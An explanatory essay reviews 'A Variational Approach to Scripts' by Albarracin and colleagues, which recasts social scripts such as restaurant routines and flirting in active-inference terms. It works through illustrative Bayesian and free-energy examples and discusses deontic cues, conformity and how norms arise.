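# "A Variational Approach to Scripts" by Mahault Albarracin and co-authors, and its account of social norms

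## Social scripts and active inference

*A Variational Approach to Scripts* is a theoretical paper by Mahault Albarracin, Axel Constant, Karl Friston and Maxwell Ramstead about how people know what to do in familiar social situations. A social script is shared knowledge of what happens, and what one does, in a familiar kind of situation, such as eating in a restaurant, borrowing a book or flirting. The authors restate this idea in terms of active inference, a framework that treats perception, learning and action as inference under one probabilistic model. *Frontiers in Psychology* published the paper on 20 July 2021 as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article. It contains no experiment or simulation, and the authors describe it as the first of several steps, with a working implementation to follow.

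According to the paper's contributions statement, Albarracin worked on script theory and its formulation in active inference. Constant and Ramstead fitted the framework to the theory and drew the figures, and Friston, the neuroscientist behind active inference, checked that the interpretation followed the mathematics. Albarracin trained as a sexologist and grew frustrated with descriptions of culture that predicted little. She learned to program while building a company that linked patients with sexologists, and then came across Ramstead and Friston's work, as she told the podcast host Andrea Hiott in *Maps are Their Own Territory with Mahault Albarracin*.

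### Where the idea of a script comes from

Scripts entered artificial intelligence in the 1970s as a way to deal with how much stories leave unsaid. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Roger Schank gave the example of a man who goes into a restaurant, finds his hamburger tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. Readers accept the waitress and the chef without difficulty, though neither has been mentioned before. Schank's explanation was that the word "restaurant" calls up a stored structure that already includes them. He defined a script as "a predetermined causal chain of conceptualizations" that describes the normal course of a familiar situation. His restaurant script, written from the customer's side, runs through entering, ordering, eating and leaving, and each action creates the conditions for the next. Hunger can also call up the script, but context matters, since a sentence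 about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not lead readers to expect a menu.

Schank worked on the idea with the psychologist Robert Abelson. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) described SAM, a program that used scripts to understand text. Their 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*, proposed that people carry hundreds of scripts, each with its roles, props, entry conditions, scenes and usual results. According to the theory, people use scripts for planning as well as for reading. For example, a hungry person picks a script that normally ends in a meal and then tries to bring about the conditions for entering it.

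In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) tested whether people share such structures by asking Stanford undergraduates to list about 20 things that people do in a routine situation. The 33 students assigned the restaurant listed 730 actions, only four of which were mentioned by just one student. The agreement depended on the instructions, however. When the experimenters had earlier asked for a boring story about a lecture, students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. The students were also a fairly uniform group, so although the lists are good evidence that a group can share a script, they are weak evidence of how widely people outside the group share it. The memory experiments are more telling. After reading a story that followed a script, people tended to remember actions the story had never mentioned, and they tended to put scrambled actions back into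 the usual order.

People can know a script without acting on it. Albarracin and colleagues build on three conditions for scripted behaviour that Abelson set out in a 1981 article. The person must have a stable mental representation of the script. The situation must present an "evoking context", meaning cues that make the script relevant. Finally, the person must enter the script, which Abelson called "the critical condition at the gap between cognition and behavior". He assumed that entry happens only when the situation satisfies an action rule that belongs to the script. For example, someone who walks past a restaurant at noon may know how lunch there would go and see the open door, but will not go in if they have no appetite or no money.

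Sociologists approached scripts through institutions. As Albarracin and colleagues read them, Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann compared an institution to a theatrical performance in which actions are set in advance and divided among roles. The institution lasts as long as people keep playing those roles. On the same reading, Erving Goffman saw institutions as inferences that people have already settled and that practice and language then confirm. A waiter and a customer can predict who will carry the plates without negotiating, because so many waiters and customers have behaved this way before, and their own behaviour adds one more case. For a newcomer, the script already exists outside any one person's mind.

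William Simon and John Gagnon brought scripts to the study of sexuality. Simon and Gagnon (1986), in *Sexual Scripts*, distinguished three levels:

- Cultural scenarios are a society's general instructions for playing a role.
- Interpersonal scripts adapt those instructions to a particular partner and setting. No scenario fits every case, so each participant has to do some of the scriptwriting.
- Intrapsychic scripts concern a person's own desires, including the inner rehearsal of how an encounter might go.

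Albarracin and colleagues draw on this tradition for their main example, a flirting script of the North American middle class. The script begins with small talk and noncommittal gestures, and moves towards more personal questions and greater closeness only as the other person responds in kind. This gradual order lets each person find out what the other wants at little risk.

Albarracin and co-authors describe Simon and Gagnon's theory less reliably. They call its scripts "fully internal" and count it as an advantage of their own model that it also covers the outside world. Yet Simon and Gagnon wrote that cultural scenarios "exist at the level of collective life". Dougherty (2025), in *Social Scripts and Sexual Agency*, also quotes a passage from Simon and Gagnon's 1973 book that gives scripts an external, interpersonal dimension as well as an internal one. Sociologists had therefore already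 described scripts as both internal and external, so the novelty of the 2021 paper has to lie in its formal treatment.

### Two distinctions and four readings

After several decades of use in different fields, the word "script" had come to cover many things. Dougherty points out that philosophers have applied it to restaurant orders, the stories people tell about their lives and racial stereotypes. He limits it to interactions between people, and defines a script as a representation of a situation and its roles, together with norms about what people in those roles may, must and must not do. Albarracin and colleagues keep the wider usage and try to organize it with two distinctions, which they treat as independent.

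Internalist and externalist views differ on where scripts exist. On the internalist view, a script is a cognitive structure, for example one encoded in a person's brain. On the externalist view, it consists of the practices, rules, standards and ways of speaking that make up an institution. Each view is incomplete on its own, because it is unclear how scripts that exist only in minds come to shape physical things such as menus, tills and the host's desk by the door, or how a particular customer picks up and acts on a script that exists only in institutions.

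The other distinction, between strong and weak scripts, comes from Abelson. A strong script fixes the order of events. In the typical North American restaurant, as Albarracin and colleagues describe it, guests reserve or wait in line, let the host seat them, order drinks, order food, eat, and pay with a 15 percent tip. Guests who seat themselves at an expensive restaurant will meet some friction. The order varies by place. For example, customers typically pay before eating in European pubs and afterwards in American bars. Within one place, the order lets people work out what comes next and what the others are trying to do.

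A weak script specifies what is typical of a situation without fixing an order. For example, people keep quiet in a library, but not as a step in a sequence. The library script also has a strong part, since a reader must register a loan before leaving with the book. Most real scripts probably mix the two.

A strong script doesn't have to be rigid either. Schank's restaurant script already had branches. A cafeteria customer takes food from a counter while another customer orders from a waitress, but both eat and pay, the events that define the script. Eickers (2023), in *Scripts and Social Cognition*, notes that Schank and Abelson's 1977 book also allowed for detours when something unexpected happens, a flexibility that some later writers overlooked. Bower and colleagues loosened the idea further by treating a restaurant visit as a fuzzy concept, with many characteristic features but few,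 if any, that every visit must have.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four readings of "script", which the restaurant and the library can illustrate:

| | Strong: fixes an order | Weak: says what is typical |
|---|---|---|
| In the head | A diner remembers that the host seats guests before they order | A reader knows that libraries are quiet places |
| In the institution | A restaurant seats, serves and bills its guests in a set sequence | A library's users keep up a convention of silence, whatever they are doing there |

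### The basics of active inference

A restaurant customer cannot see a script or a waiter's intentions, so she has to infer what kind of situation she is in from things she can see, such as a desk by the door, a sign or a gesture. In active inference, the facts she cannot observe directly are called hidden states, and what reaches her senses are called observations. The generative process is how the world actually produces those observations, while the generative model is her own probabilistic model of how they come about. The two interact through her observations, which the world supplies, and her actions, which change the world.

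Suppose that she is a traveller who enters an unfamiliar place to eat and does not know whether customers pay before the meal or after it. Her generative model has four main parts, which the literature labels with letters:

- A links hidden states to observations. It holds, for instance, the probability of seeing a menu chalked up behind the bar if this is a place where one pays first.
- B links states to later states. It holds the probability that she will go from "not yet served" to "waiting for food" if she orders at the bar.
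- C holds her preferences over observations, such as a plate of food in front of her and no annoyed looks from the staff. The preferences concern what she would observe, and not the hidden states themselves.
- D holds her beliefs about the starting state, before she has looked around.

A policy is a sequence of actions she may choose, such as ordering at the bar, paying and then sitting down. Different actions make different changes of state likely, so Albarracin and colleagues describe choosing a policy as choosing among B matrices, each representing a different path into the future.

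To interpret the chalked menu exactly, the traveller would have to add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that might lie behind it. With two states that is easy, but with very many it becomes impossible in practice. Variational inference avoids the sum. It starts from a guess about the hidden states, written q(s), and adjusts the guess until a score called variational free energy, or F, is as low as it can be. Albarracin and colleagues explain the score in words. In the usual notation it is:

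F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

Here s is the hidden state and o is the observation. The traveller's belief before the observation is p(s), and p(o|s) is the probability in A of that observation in each state. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when the two are the same. The term KL[q(s) || p(s)] is the complexity, which measures how much the observation has changed her beliefs. The accuracy, E_q[ln p(o|s)], is the average log probability of what she saw, weighted by her current beliefs. Because accuracy is subtracted, F is low when her beliefs account well for the observation without moving further than necessary from p(s).

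An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. The traveller starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that customers pay first. Chalked menus hang in 80 percent of the places where customers pay first and in 20 percent of the others, and she sees a chalked menu. The table lists scores for three beliefs she might then adopt, calculated with natural logarithms.

| Probability that one pays first | Complexity | Negative accuracy | F |
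|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (she ignores the menu) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 (she is certain) | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Ignoring the evidence and jumping to certainty score equally badly. The best-scoring belief is 0.8, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives. At that belief F is 0.69, which is the surprise of the observation under her model, −ln p(o), and no belief can make F lower. According to *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, Friston's larger proposal is that living things maintain themselves by keeping their average surprise low over the long run.

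The formula has no social content of its own. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* describes variational free energy as just a mathematical measure of dissimilarity, and the biological content of Friston's theory has to come from somewhere else. Similarly, an account of this kind can explain things about restaurants and libraries only through the particular probabilities and preferences that a modeller puts into A, B, C and D.

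F scores beliefs about something the traveller has already seen, but choosing a policy depends on things she has yet to see. Active inference therefore scores policies by their expected free energy, G, and a lower score is again better. A policy scores well if it will probably lead to the observations she prefers, and also if it will probably tell her something about the hidden states. If she sits down at once, a waiter may come, or she may wait a long time without being served. Asking the barman brings no food, but it tells her how the place works, so asking first and ordering afterwards can have the lowest G. On her next visit she would learn nothing by asking, so her choice would depend only on her preferences.

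Active inference looks well suited to scripts that exist partly in people's heads and partly in institutions, because it includes both an agent's model and the world outside it. The model also keeps B separate from A, C and D, so it can represent both order and typical features. Albarracin and colleagues knew of early attempts in artificial intelligence to formalise scripts, but of no formal model that adequately covered all the uses of the word, and without one they found it hard to compare theories from different fields. They set out to give a single formal account of all four readings, in which a script is either strong or weak and is located either in the head or in the institution.

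## How the paper turns a script into a probabilistic model

Someone who knows the restaurant script knows what restaurants are typically like and the order in which events happen there. Albarracin and colleagues place the first kind of knowledge, weak scripts, in A, D and C of the generative model, and the second, strong scripts, in B and C.

| Part of the model | Weak script | Strong script | Restaurant example |
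|---|---|---|---|
| A: from hidden states to observations | Yes | | A table-service restaurant probably has a host's desk |
| B: from states to later states | | Yes | Guests who have eaten go on to pay |
| C: preferences over observations | Yes | Yes | Guests like to see food arrive and staff who are not annoyed |
| D: beliefs about the starting state | Yes | | Before going in, a guest thinks this is probably a restaurant |

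The important feature of A is how an observation's probability differs between situations. Similarly, Bower and colleagues called an event "diagnostic" of an activity if the two tend to be present or absent together. Eating is very common in restaurants but not very diagnostic, because people eat in many other places. A host's desk is much more diagnostic, since few other places to eat have one.

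C is used for both weak and strong scripts, so the formal distinction between them is less clear than the verbal one. A library user may prefer to hear no complaints about noise, which belongs to the weak part of the library script, and to leave with a registered book, which is where the strong part ends. Both are preferences over observations, and C does not label either as weak or strong. Weak scripts are also hard to model without B, because a reader who keeps quiet to avoid a complaint needs B to predict that talking would bring one.

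The paper also gives three versions of the mapping. The table uses the one from the main text, which is the most detailed. In the caption to the main figure, weak scripts include beliefs about transitions, which belong to strong scripts in the main text, and a strong script is the sequence of hidden states that the agent infers. The discussion section reduces the mapping to A for weak scripts and B for strong ones.

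B can also represent an order that is only partly fixed. If one event nearly always follows another, its probability in B is close to 1, and if several events could come next, B spreads the probability among them. Hue and Erickson (1991), in *Normative Studies of Sequence Strength and Scene Structure of 30 Scripts*, measured how far people agree about order. For each script, 16 students saw every possible pair of 12 actions and marked which came earlier. A score of 1 meant they always agreed with a standard order, and 0.5 meant the script had no order. Grocery shopping scored 0.98, going to a restaurant 0.93 and taking a photograph 0.81. Students disagreed more about actions within a scene, such as ordering, than about actions from different scenes. The activities were mostly orderly, so the study can't show how loose a script may get, but it suggests that some scripts have a stricter order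 than others.

Albarracin and colleagues model scripts outside the head with the matching parts of the generative process. A customer's B encodes her belief that payment follows the meal, while the restaurant's practice determines whether it does. The figure gives the outside world a likelihood and transitions but no preferences, although the text also describes the niche as having its own generative model. It is therefore unclear where an institution's counterpart to C would be.

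### Two levels: roles and events

In flirting, the right next step depends on what the two people take themselves to be doing. Albarracin and colleagues therefore give the agent's model two levels. The upper level changes slowly and concerns the role a person is playing, while the lower level follows the events of the conversation. Their flirting example runs roughly like this:

1. At the upper level, a person believes that they are playing an attractive role in the eyes of a possible partner.
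2. This belief sets D at the lower level, so the person expects the encounter to start at a low level of intimacy.
3. At the lower level, A links what the person sees and hears to degrees of intimacy. A greeting or a question about the other's name counts as low. The person's policy is to increase intimacy with each step, since starting too high would be unattractive.
4. The upper level treats the inferred state of the conversation as an observation. If the partner asks questions in return and moves closer, the person keeps their belief about the role. If the partner does neither, the person may infer that the interaction is not attractive and change course.

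In the figure, each upper-level cycle spans two lower-level cycles, though it could span more. The upper level also contains broad cultural assumptions. The paper's example is a belief that the world contains men and women, who are likely to present themselves differently. Culture changes much more slowly than a conversation, so a modeller can treat it as a fixed prior while the conversation lasts, which the authors consider a computational advantage.

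The example omits some important numbers, such as how often shy people stay silent. A partner who doesn't return a question may be uninterested or shy, so how much the silence should change the person's belief depends on that number. The authors add that it is "safer to assume" a lack of interest when the partner does not respond. That advice reflects both probability and how bad it would be to press on with someone unwilling. In the model, C would have to represent how bad that is.

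### A worked example

Suppose a visitor opens the door of a place that could be a table-service restaurant or a pub. All the numbers here are illustrative. She gives the two possibilities equal odds, which is her D. In her A, the probability of seeing a host's desk is 0.8 in a restaurant and 0.1 in a pub. She sees a desk, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(restaurant | desk) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89

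She can now work out when she will have to pay. Say that her B puts the probability that payment follows the meal at 0.9 in a restaurant and 0.1 in a pub. Then:

P(pay afterwards | desk) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.81

If she had seen no desk, her belief that she was in a restaurant would have fallen to 0.18, and she would have put the probability of paying afterwards at only 0.25. The weak script helps her recognize the kind of place, and from that she infers which strong script to expect. This gives her only a prediction. To decide whether to wait by the desk or walk to the bar, she also needs the preferences in C, such as a preference for being served without annoying anyone.

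### Whether scripts make inference cheaper

Albarracin and colleagues argue that people with a script don't have to sample their surroundings at random to find out which social goal applies, and make fewer mistakes in pursuing it. In mathematical terms, they say that scripts allow accurate prediction with minimal complexity, meaning little change of belief. The visitor's case can test this. In the table below, she sees the same desk each time but arrives with different beliefs. Scores are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and F may differ from the sum of its parts by 0.01 because of rounding.

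| Belief in the restaurant before seeing the desk | Belief afterwards | Complexity | Negative accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no script) | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 (a script that fits) | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.15 (a script that does not fit) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| 0.01 (a wrong script, held very firmly) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 2.15 | 2.23 |

A script that fits the situation cuts the complexity from 0.34 to 0.10, and a wrong one raises it to 0.50, so the paper's claim holds only when the script fits. The last row shows why complexity alone is a poor guide. A visitor who is almost sure she is in a pub barely changes her mind when she sees the desk, so her complexity is even lower than with the right script. But her beliefs account very badly for the desk, and her F is the highest of the four.

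Complexity also measures how much a belief changes, not how much time or energy is spent. Every row of the table uses the same arithmetic. A script would save time or energy if it let the visitor consider fewer possibilities or look around less before acting. This seems plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

### Variation between people and groups

The table also shows how two people can see the same thing and expect different events. A visitor who arrives with the 0.85 belief gives paying afterwards a probability of 0.88, while one who arrives with the 0.15 belief gives it 0.57. These two visitors differ only in D. People may also differ in A, if they have learned to read a sign differently, or in B, if they come from places where people pay at different times. According to Albarracin and colleagues, groups share such probabilities because their members grow up with similar practices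 and stories, but members still vary because each helps interpret what the group shares.

This lets researchers describe variation precisely. To explain that variation, they would need independent evidence about the probabilities. Otherwise, they could choose numbers after the fact to match almost any difference in behaviour.

*Enacting Gender* (Albarracin and Poirier, 2022) develops the most detailed case of variation. It describes scripts in terms of affordances, the actions that surroundings make possible for a person with certain abilities and habits. When a guest waits at a restaurant's entrance, the staff can offer a table, and once seated with a menu, the guest can choose. Each action changes what people can do next, so the surroundings supply much of the order. On this account, a script is a sequence of these loops, shared between a person and their surroundings, and nobody has to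 memorize all of it.

One setting can support several scripts. An experienced customer sees a restaurant's entrance as a place to wait for a table, but also as the way to the cash register or the restroom. Which script the customer follows depends on which possibility stands out at the time. People can also reuse parts of one script in another. When fast-food restaurants appeared, customers already knew from shops and school cafeterias how to walk up to a counter. They only had to learn which kind of restaurant to do this in.

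Albarracin and Poirier apply this to gender, which they understand as people acting out the possibilities that a culture reserves for one gender or another. Their simplest example is public restrooms. Two doors, marked for different people, lead to the same basic facility, and most people choose one without thinking. A trans or gender-nonconforming person may have to weigh how well each door matches their identity and how others will react. Removing the signs would change the script for everyone. They also discuss women in male-dominated industries, who may have to combine a script for being feminine with one for being taken seriously as a colleague. If enough people work out similar combinations and recognize each other's, these can become new scripts.

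The account explains how scripts can change without everyone relearning them from scratch, but it is conceptual and includes no simulation. It also does not fit perfectly with the 2021 model, which represents the order of events in the agent's own B. The two are compatible if B holds only short-range expectations and the surroundings provide the rest, but neither paper specifies how much each contributes.

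### Comparison with earlier models

Albarracin and colleagues claim several advantages over earlier theories, some more convincing than others. They say that Schank and Abelson's model mostly covers strong scripts, which is fair given the model's emphasis on causal chains. But Schank also described a script as a set of slots with requirements on what can fill them, which covers some of what is typical of a situation.

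The comparison also leaves out how Schank's theory changed. In *Language and Memory* (1980), he discussed a finding by Bower, Black and Turner that people confused stories about visits to the dentist with stories about visits to the doctor. This would be hard to explain if each kind of visit had its own stored script, so Schank concluded that there is no dentist script in memory, at least not as a list of events. People instead assemble one when they need it, partly from general knowledge, for example about waiting rooms. He also discussed a restaurant in Boston where customers paid before eating, and a first visit to Burger King, which someone who knows McDonald's understands by being reminded of it and noting the differences. Schank therefore already had an account of new variants and of differences between people, and it resembles the later explanation of fast food in *Enacting Gender*.

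The paper's treatment of frames has a similar problem. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, defined a frame as a data structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Albarracin and colleagues object that frames require fairly certain knowledge, and that frame and schema theories cannot explain how people take in new concepts. The first objection is partly right, since the top levels of a frame hold what is always true of the situation. But the lower levels contain default assumptions that Minsky described as "attached loosely", so better information can replace them. He called his ways of reasoning by analogy and partial match "basically uncertain methods". He also addressed learning, proposing that if no stored frame fits and the matter is important enough, a person adapts the best one available and remembers the result. This was only a sketch,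 and Minsky admitted that his scheme had many gaps.

Active inference adds a rule for how far each new observation should move a person's beliefs, which Minsky's frames lacked. In Minsky's account, a visitor who sees a host's desk might call up a restaurant frame, with payment after the meal as a default that stays until something displaces it. In the probabilistic version, she still assigns an 11 percent probability to being in a pub, and her expectation about payment takes that into account.

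The paper is less convincing when it says that Simon and Gagnon restricted scripts to sex. Their 1986 article introduces scripts as a metaphor for how people produce behaviour in social life generally, and only then applies them to sexuality. They also explained variation. People in some societies share most meanings across the different areas of life, but where they share fewer, the same role may call for quite different behaviour at home and at work, which leaves individuals more to work out for themselves.

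Simon and Gagnon thought that people form their desires partly through their experience of social life. In the 2021 model, desires would belong in C. Albarracin and colleagues say that agents can learn C from observations, but they do not show how this would happen for something like sexual desire. Simon and Gagnon therefore say more about where a preference comes from, though the model makes its effect on behaviour easier to state.

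### What the model leaves out

The 2021 paper concludes by describing its result as a "principled, computational model", but it leaves the mathematical formalization to future work, and the main figure should be treated as a heuristic flowchart, according to its caption. The figure shows which parts influence which, but it does not define the hidden states or give any probabilities. To simulate the flirting script, a programmer would have to decide, for example, how many levels of intimacy there are and how strongly a smile indicates each of them, and different choices could produce different behaviour.

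Albarracin and colleagues did not fit the model to data, although some suitable data already existed. Hue and Erickson's judgements of order could inform B, and the lists that Bower and colleagues collected give some idea of which events people consider typical. Neither dataset could be used directly in the model, because people may fail to mention an event that happens every time, and agreement about which of two actions comes first is not the probability that one directly follows the other. Albarracin and colleagues could still have checked the model against both.

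The paper also leaves the learning of new concepts to later work. Suppose the visitor walks into a supper club in someone's home and sees a living room. Her A gives this observation a probability of 0.02 in a restaurant and 0.01 in a pub. If she starts from even odds, Bayes' rule raises her belief in the restaurant to 0.67. Her lowest possible F is 4.2, far higher than in any row of the table, which indicates a poor fit. But she can only divide her belief between restaurant and pub. To recognize a supper club, she would need a third hidden state, with new entries in A and B. Albarracin and colleagues expect new concepts to form when existing ones cluster together, but they give no rule for when this should happen.

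## How scripts are shared and why people follow them

A restaurant meal or a flirtation between two people goes smoothly only if their scripts match to some extent. Albarracin and colleagues explain this match by saying that members of a group "share" a generative model, but they use "share" in three senses.

### What it means to share a model

In the strictest sense of sharing, every member has the same model with the same numbers in A, B, C and D. Albarracin and colleagues first use this sense when they describe earlier work on how a body shape can emerge from many components that each engage in active inference. That result depended on all the components having identical models. They use it again when they write that a niche, meaning the physical and social surroundings that a group shapes and is shaped by, has one matrix of probabilities for each concept.

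A looser sense of "shared" requires only that people's models are similar enough for them to predict one another. Albarracin and colleagues use this sense when they discuss human cultures, and they need it to allow for differences between members of the same group.

In the third sense, people share their surroundings, so they learn from similar things. For example, people who often eat out in the same town will see similar menus and the same order of service.

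Common surroundings can make people's models similar without making them identical. Suppose two newcomers are learning whether customers in a town pay after the meal. One has experienced eight meals paid for afterwards and two paid for beforehand, and the other has experienced the reverse, so they put the probability of paying afterwards at 0.80 and 0.20. Both then watch the same 90 meals, and customers pay afterwards for 81 of them. With their earlier counts included, the first newcomer's total is 89 out of 100 and the second's is 83 out of 100. Their expectations still differ, but they now agree well enough to eat together.

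The paper's example of a bar that offers women free drinks shows why the three senses need separating. Albarracin and colleagues first say that the offer signals a probable script of heterosexual seduction, in which customers will have to present themselves as men or women for others to read them correctly. Later they explain what the offer assumes. People who want to flirt with women can gather from it that some women will be there. The bar would lose money if only women came, so it must also expect paying men. The offer also assumes that women need an incentive to come, while the presence of women is enough for men. Albarracin and colleagues infer that women are not expected to take the lead in flirting in this script.

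The customers in this example cannot have identical models, because the men and women come for different reasons and so differ in C. But they do need similar expectations about who approaches whom. The sign outside gives them a common observation, but they may interpret it differently. A group of friends may see only a cheap night out, while some of the men inside take the women's presence to mean that they are interested. These customers differ in the probabilities in A that connect the offer with people's intentions, so some unwelcome approaches are likely.

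### Deontic cues and deontic value

Albarracin and colleagues use deontic cues to explain why people follow the scripts they share. These cues are features of the surroundings that signal what one is supposed to do, and the paper identifies them with the "evoking context" in Abelson's conditions for scripted behaviour. In the bar, for instance, dimmed lights and slow music late in the evening may signal to customers that they should have reached a certain point in the flirting script.

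The idea comes from Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, whose main example is a red traffic light at 4 a.m. with nobody around. A pedestrian who waits gains no safety, avoids no disapproval and learns nothing. Expected free energy, G, therefore favours crossing. To explain why some people wait anyway, the 2019 model lets the red light support a policy directly:

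ln P(policy | cue) = ln P(cue | policy) + ln P(policy) + constant

ln P(policy) = −G + constant

The constants only make the probabilities of all the policies add up to 1. The cue contributes the term ln P(cue | policy), and the name "deontic value" fits this term best. *Representation Wars* (Constant, Clark and Friston, 2021) uses the name this way, although the 2019 paper uses it for the whole left-hand side of the first equation.

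P(cue | policy) represents how often the pedestrian has met a red light when stopping and how often when going. It is conditioned on the policy even though the light comes before the decision. If red lights have nearly always accompanied stopping, seeing one is good evidence that she is stopping now. Active inference treats choosing an action as inferring which action one is already engaged in, so this evidence makes her more likely to stop.

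Say that G is 2 for stopping and 1 for going. These and the other numbers below are illustrative. Without a light, the probability of stopping is:

e^−2 / (e^−2 + e^−1) = 0.27

Now suppose that she has met a red light on 90 percent of the occasions when she stopped and on 5 percent of those when she went. Then:

0.9e^−2 / (0.9e^−2 + 0.05e^−1) = 0.87

The light multiplies the odds of stopping by 18, which is 0.9 divided by 0.05. The next table adds two cases.

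| Situation | G for stopping | G for going | P(red given stopping) | P(red given going) | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 2 | 1 | – | – | 0.27 |
| A light that people nearly always obey | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| A light that people often ignore | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| A light that people nearly always obey, but she is rushing to a hospital | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

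The third row shows that the colour red has no effect of its own. Where people often cross on red, the light barely changes the probability of stopping. The last row helps to interpret Constant and colleagues' claim that deontic value does not vary with a person's preferences or uncertainty. Being in a hurry changes a pedestrian's choice but not the cue's contribution to it.

The 2019 paper offers its model as an explanation of why some people stop at a red light at 4 a.m. and others do not. The model can fit either kind of person with suitable likelihoods, so it needs an independent estimate of those likelihoods, for example from records of how often people in a particular town cross on red. Constant and colleagues describe their model as purely theoretical and provide no such estimate.

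### Where the cue enters the model

The later papers disagree about what a cue acts on. In the 2019 equation, a cue adds support for a policy on top of the policy's G score. Constant, Clark and Friston argue that a deontic action can occur without using G or any beliefs about hidden states. They imagine a parent whose child runs towards the sea. At first the parent has to work out whether the child is in danger. After many visits to the beach, merely stepping onto the sand makes the parent take hold of the child.

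"A Variational Approach to Scripts" (2021) repeats the direct link from cue to policy when it introduces deontic value. In its explanation of the main figure, however, the cue biases a hidden state at the upper level of the model, which concerns a person's role. In this version, dimmed lights first change what a customer believes about the encounter, and this belief then affects which policy the customer chooses.

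The two versions predict different behaviour when a cue is misleading. If the lights in the bar dim because of an electrical fault, the figure's version lets a customer who realizes this discount the cue, because the fault explains the dimness. With a purely direct link, the dim lights would still push the customer towards the usual next step. People can respond in either way, which may be why Constant, Clark and Friston include both routes. In their account, people act out of habit until something unexpected happens, which triggers slower inference.

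### How repeated action entrenches a cue

According to the 2019 paper, a cue becomes established because people's actions leave traces in their surroundings that guide later actions. The model represents these traces as counts. The probability of an outcome at a place is that outcome's count divided by the total count for all outcomes there.

One more person's choice changes an older custom less than a newer one. If nine walkers have gone left at a fork in a woodland path and one has gone right, the probability of going left is 9/10, or 0.900. Another walker going left raises it to 10/11, or 0.909, and one going right lowers it to 0.818. With counts of 90 and 10, the probability also starts at 0.900, but another walker going left raises it only to 91/101, or 0.901, and one going right lowers it only to 0.891. Eight walkers in a row would have to go right to make the two directions equally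 likely on the newer path, and 80 on the older one.

This helps to explain why old conventions are hard to shift, but it suits a footpath, which walkers wear down, better than a traffic light, which pedestrians don't change by crossing on red. Constant and colleagues say that a traffic light would have little authority if people could turn it green whenever they liked. Disobedience weakens the link between the light and stopping, which belongs to P(cue | policy). A full model would need one set of counts for how the surroundings change and another for what people learn from them. The 2019 paper gives a formula for the first and describes the second mostly in words.

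### The argument for conformity

Together, the papers suggest an argument for why people conform:

1. Agents choose policies partly to reduce their uncertainty.
2. For social animals such as humans, other people are a main source of uncertainty.
3. Shared cues make people's behaviour easier to predict.
4. Agents will therefore tend to follow shared cues.

The first premise is part of the definition of G, and the second is plausible for anyone who has to work out what a stranger wants. But the conclusion does not follow without a further step. A driver benefits when everyone else obeys traffic lights, but this alone gives the driver no reason to obey them.

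Tison (2025), in *From regularity to normativity*, discusses a proposal by Theriault and colleagues that could fill the gap. When someone behaves unexpectedly, other people revise their expectations and change their behavior, which makes them harder for the first person to predict. For example, a customer who walks behind the counter to pour a drink will soon find it much harder to predict what the staff will do. Being predictable therefore helps keep others predictable. The argument works well for a restaurant, where people react at once, but nobody reacts at an empty crossing, so there it has to rely on what the pedestrian learned on busier occasions.

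Experiments give the argument some indirect support. Constant and colleagues cite Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's variant of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judged the size of visual targets after hearing others' answers. Deutsch and Gerard found that the wish for approval did not fully account for conformity, and that people also treated the answers as evidence. In another study that the 2019 paper cites, participants comparing objects were more likely to follow the majority when they doubted their own ability and when enough others had given the same answer. In the model's terms, those participants had weak prior beliefs and the cue had high counts. But the experimenters did not measure deontic value, and any theory on which people learn from others would predict similar results. Constant and colleagues say that further experiments and simulations are needed to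 show whether deontic cues produce such effects.

The argument also explains less about people who know a place well. A regular at a restaurant has little left to learn from watching other diners, so reducing uncertainty about the place is no longer a reason for her to copy them. If she still follows the script, it must be because of her preferences, her habits or the reactions she expects from others.

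### From a regularity to an obligation

Even a complete explanation of conformity might not explain norms. Wildebeest can gather at the same watering hole, and walkers can all take the same path because it is the easiest, without thinking that anyone ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and a 0.87 probability that a pedestrian will stop is not such a rule.

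Tison replies that people do more than predict what others will do. In active inference, an agent can respond to a failed prediction by changing either the prediction or the world. If one member of a group leaves the usual path, the others can learn that people sometimes go another way, or they can scold that person until the old prediction comes true again. Their choice depends on how firmly they hold the prediction and how easily they can influence the other person. *From regularity to normativity* treats such scolding as a social sanction, and the expectation behind it as a normative attitude once enough of the group shares and enforces it.

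The paper tests this with a school bully who expects other children to hand over their lunch money and hits those who refuse. The bully also makes a prediction come true by punishing people, but nobody would call the result a norm. Many theorists would separate the two cases by third-party punishment, in which people punish violations that do not affect them. That test is hard to apply in active inference, because everyone has some interest in a predictable environment. The paper instead separates them by what makes the punishment effective. The bully relies on physical strength, whereas a spectator who criticizes a cheat at cards relies on a widespread expectation that players follow the rules. If most of the children came to expect the payments and enforced them on one another, the bully's demand would become a norm.

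This is a reasonable account of what a group treats as obligatory, but it leaves open whether the group is right. A norm of paying the bully would be as unjust as the original threat. The account also makes the difference between a preference and a norm a matter of degree, which Albarracin and co-authors regard as an advantage.

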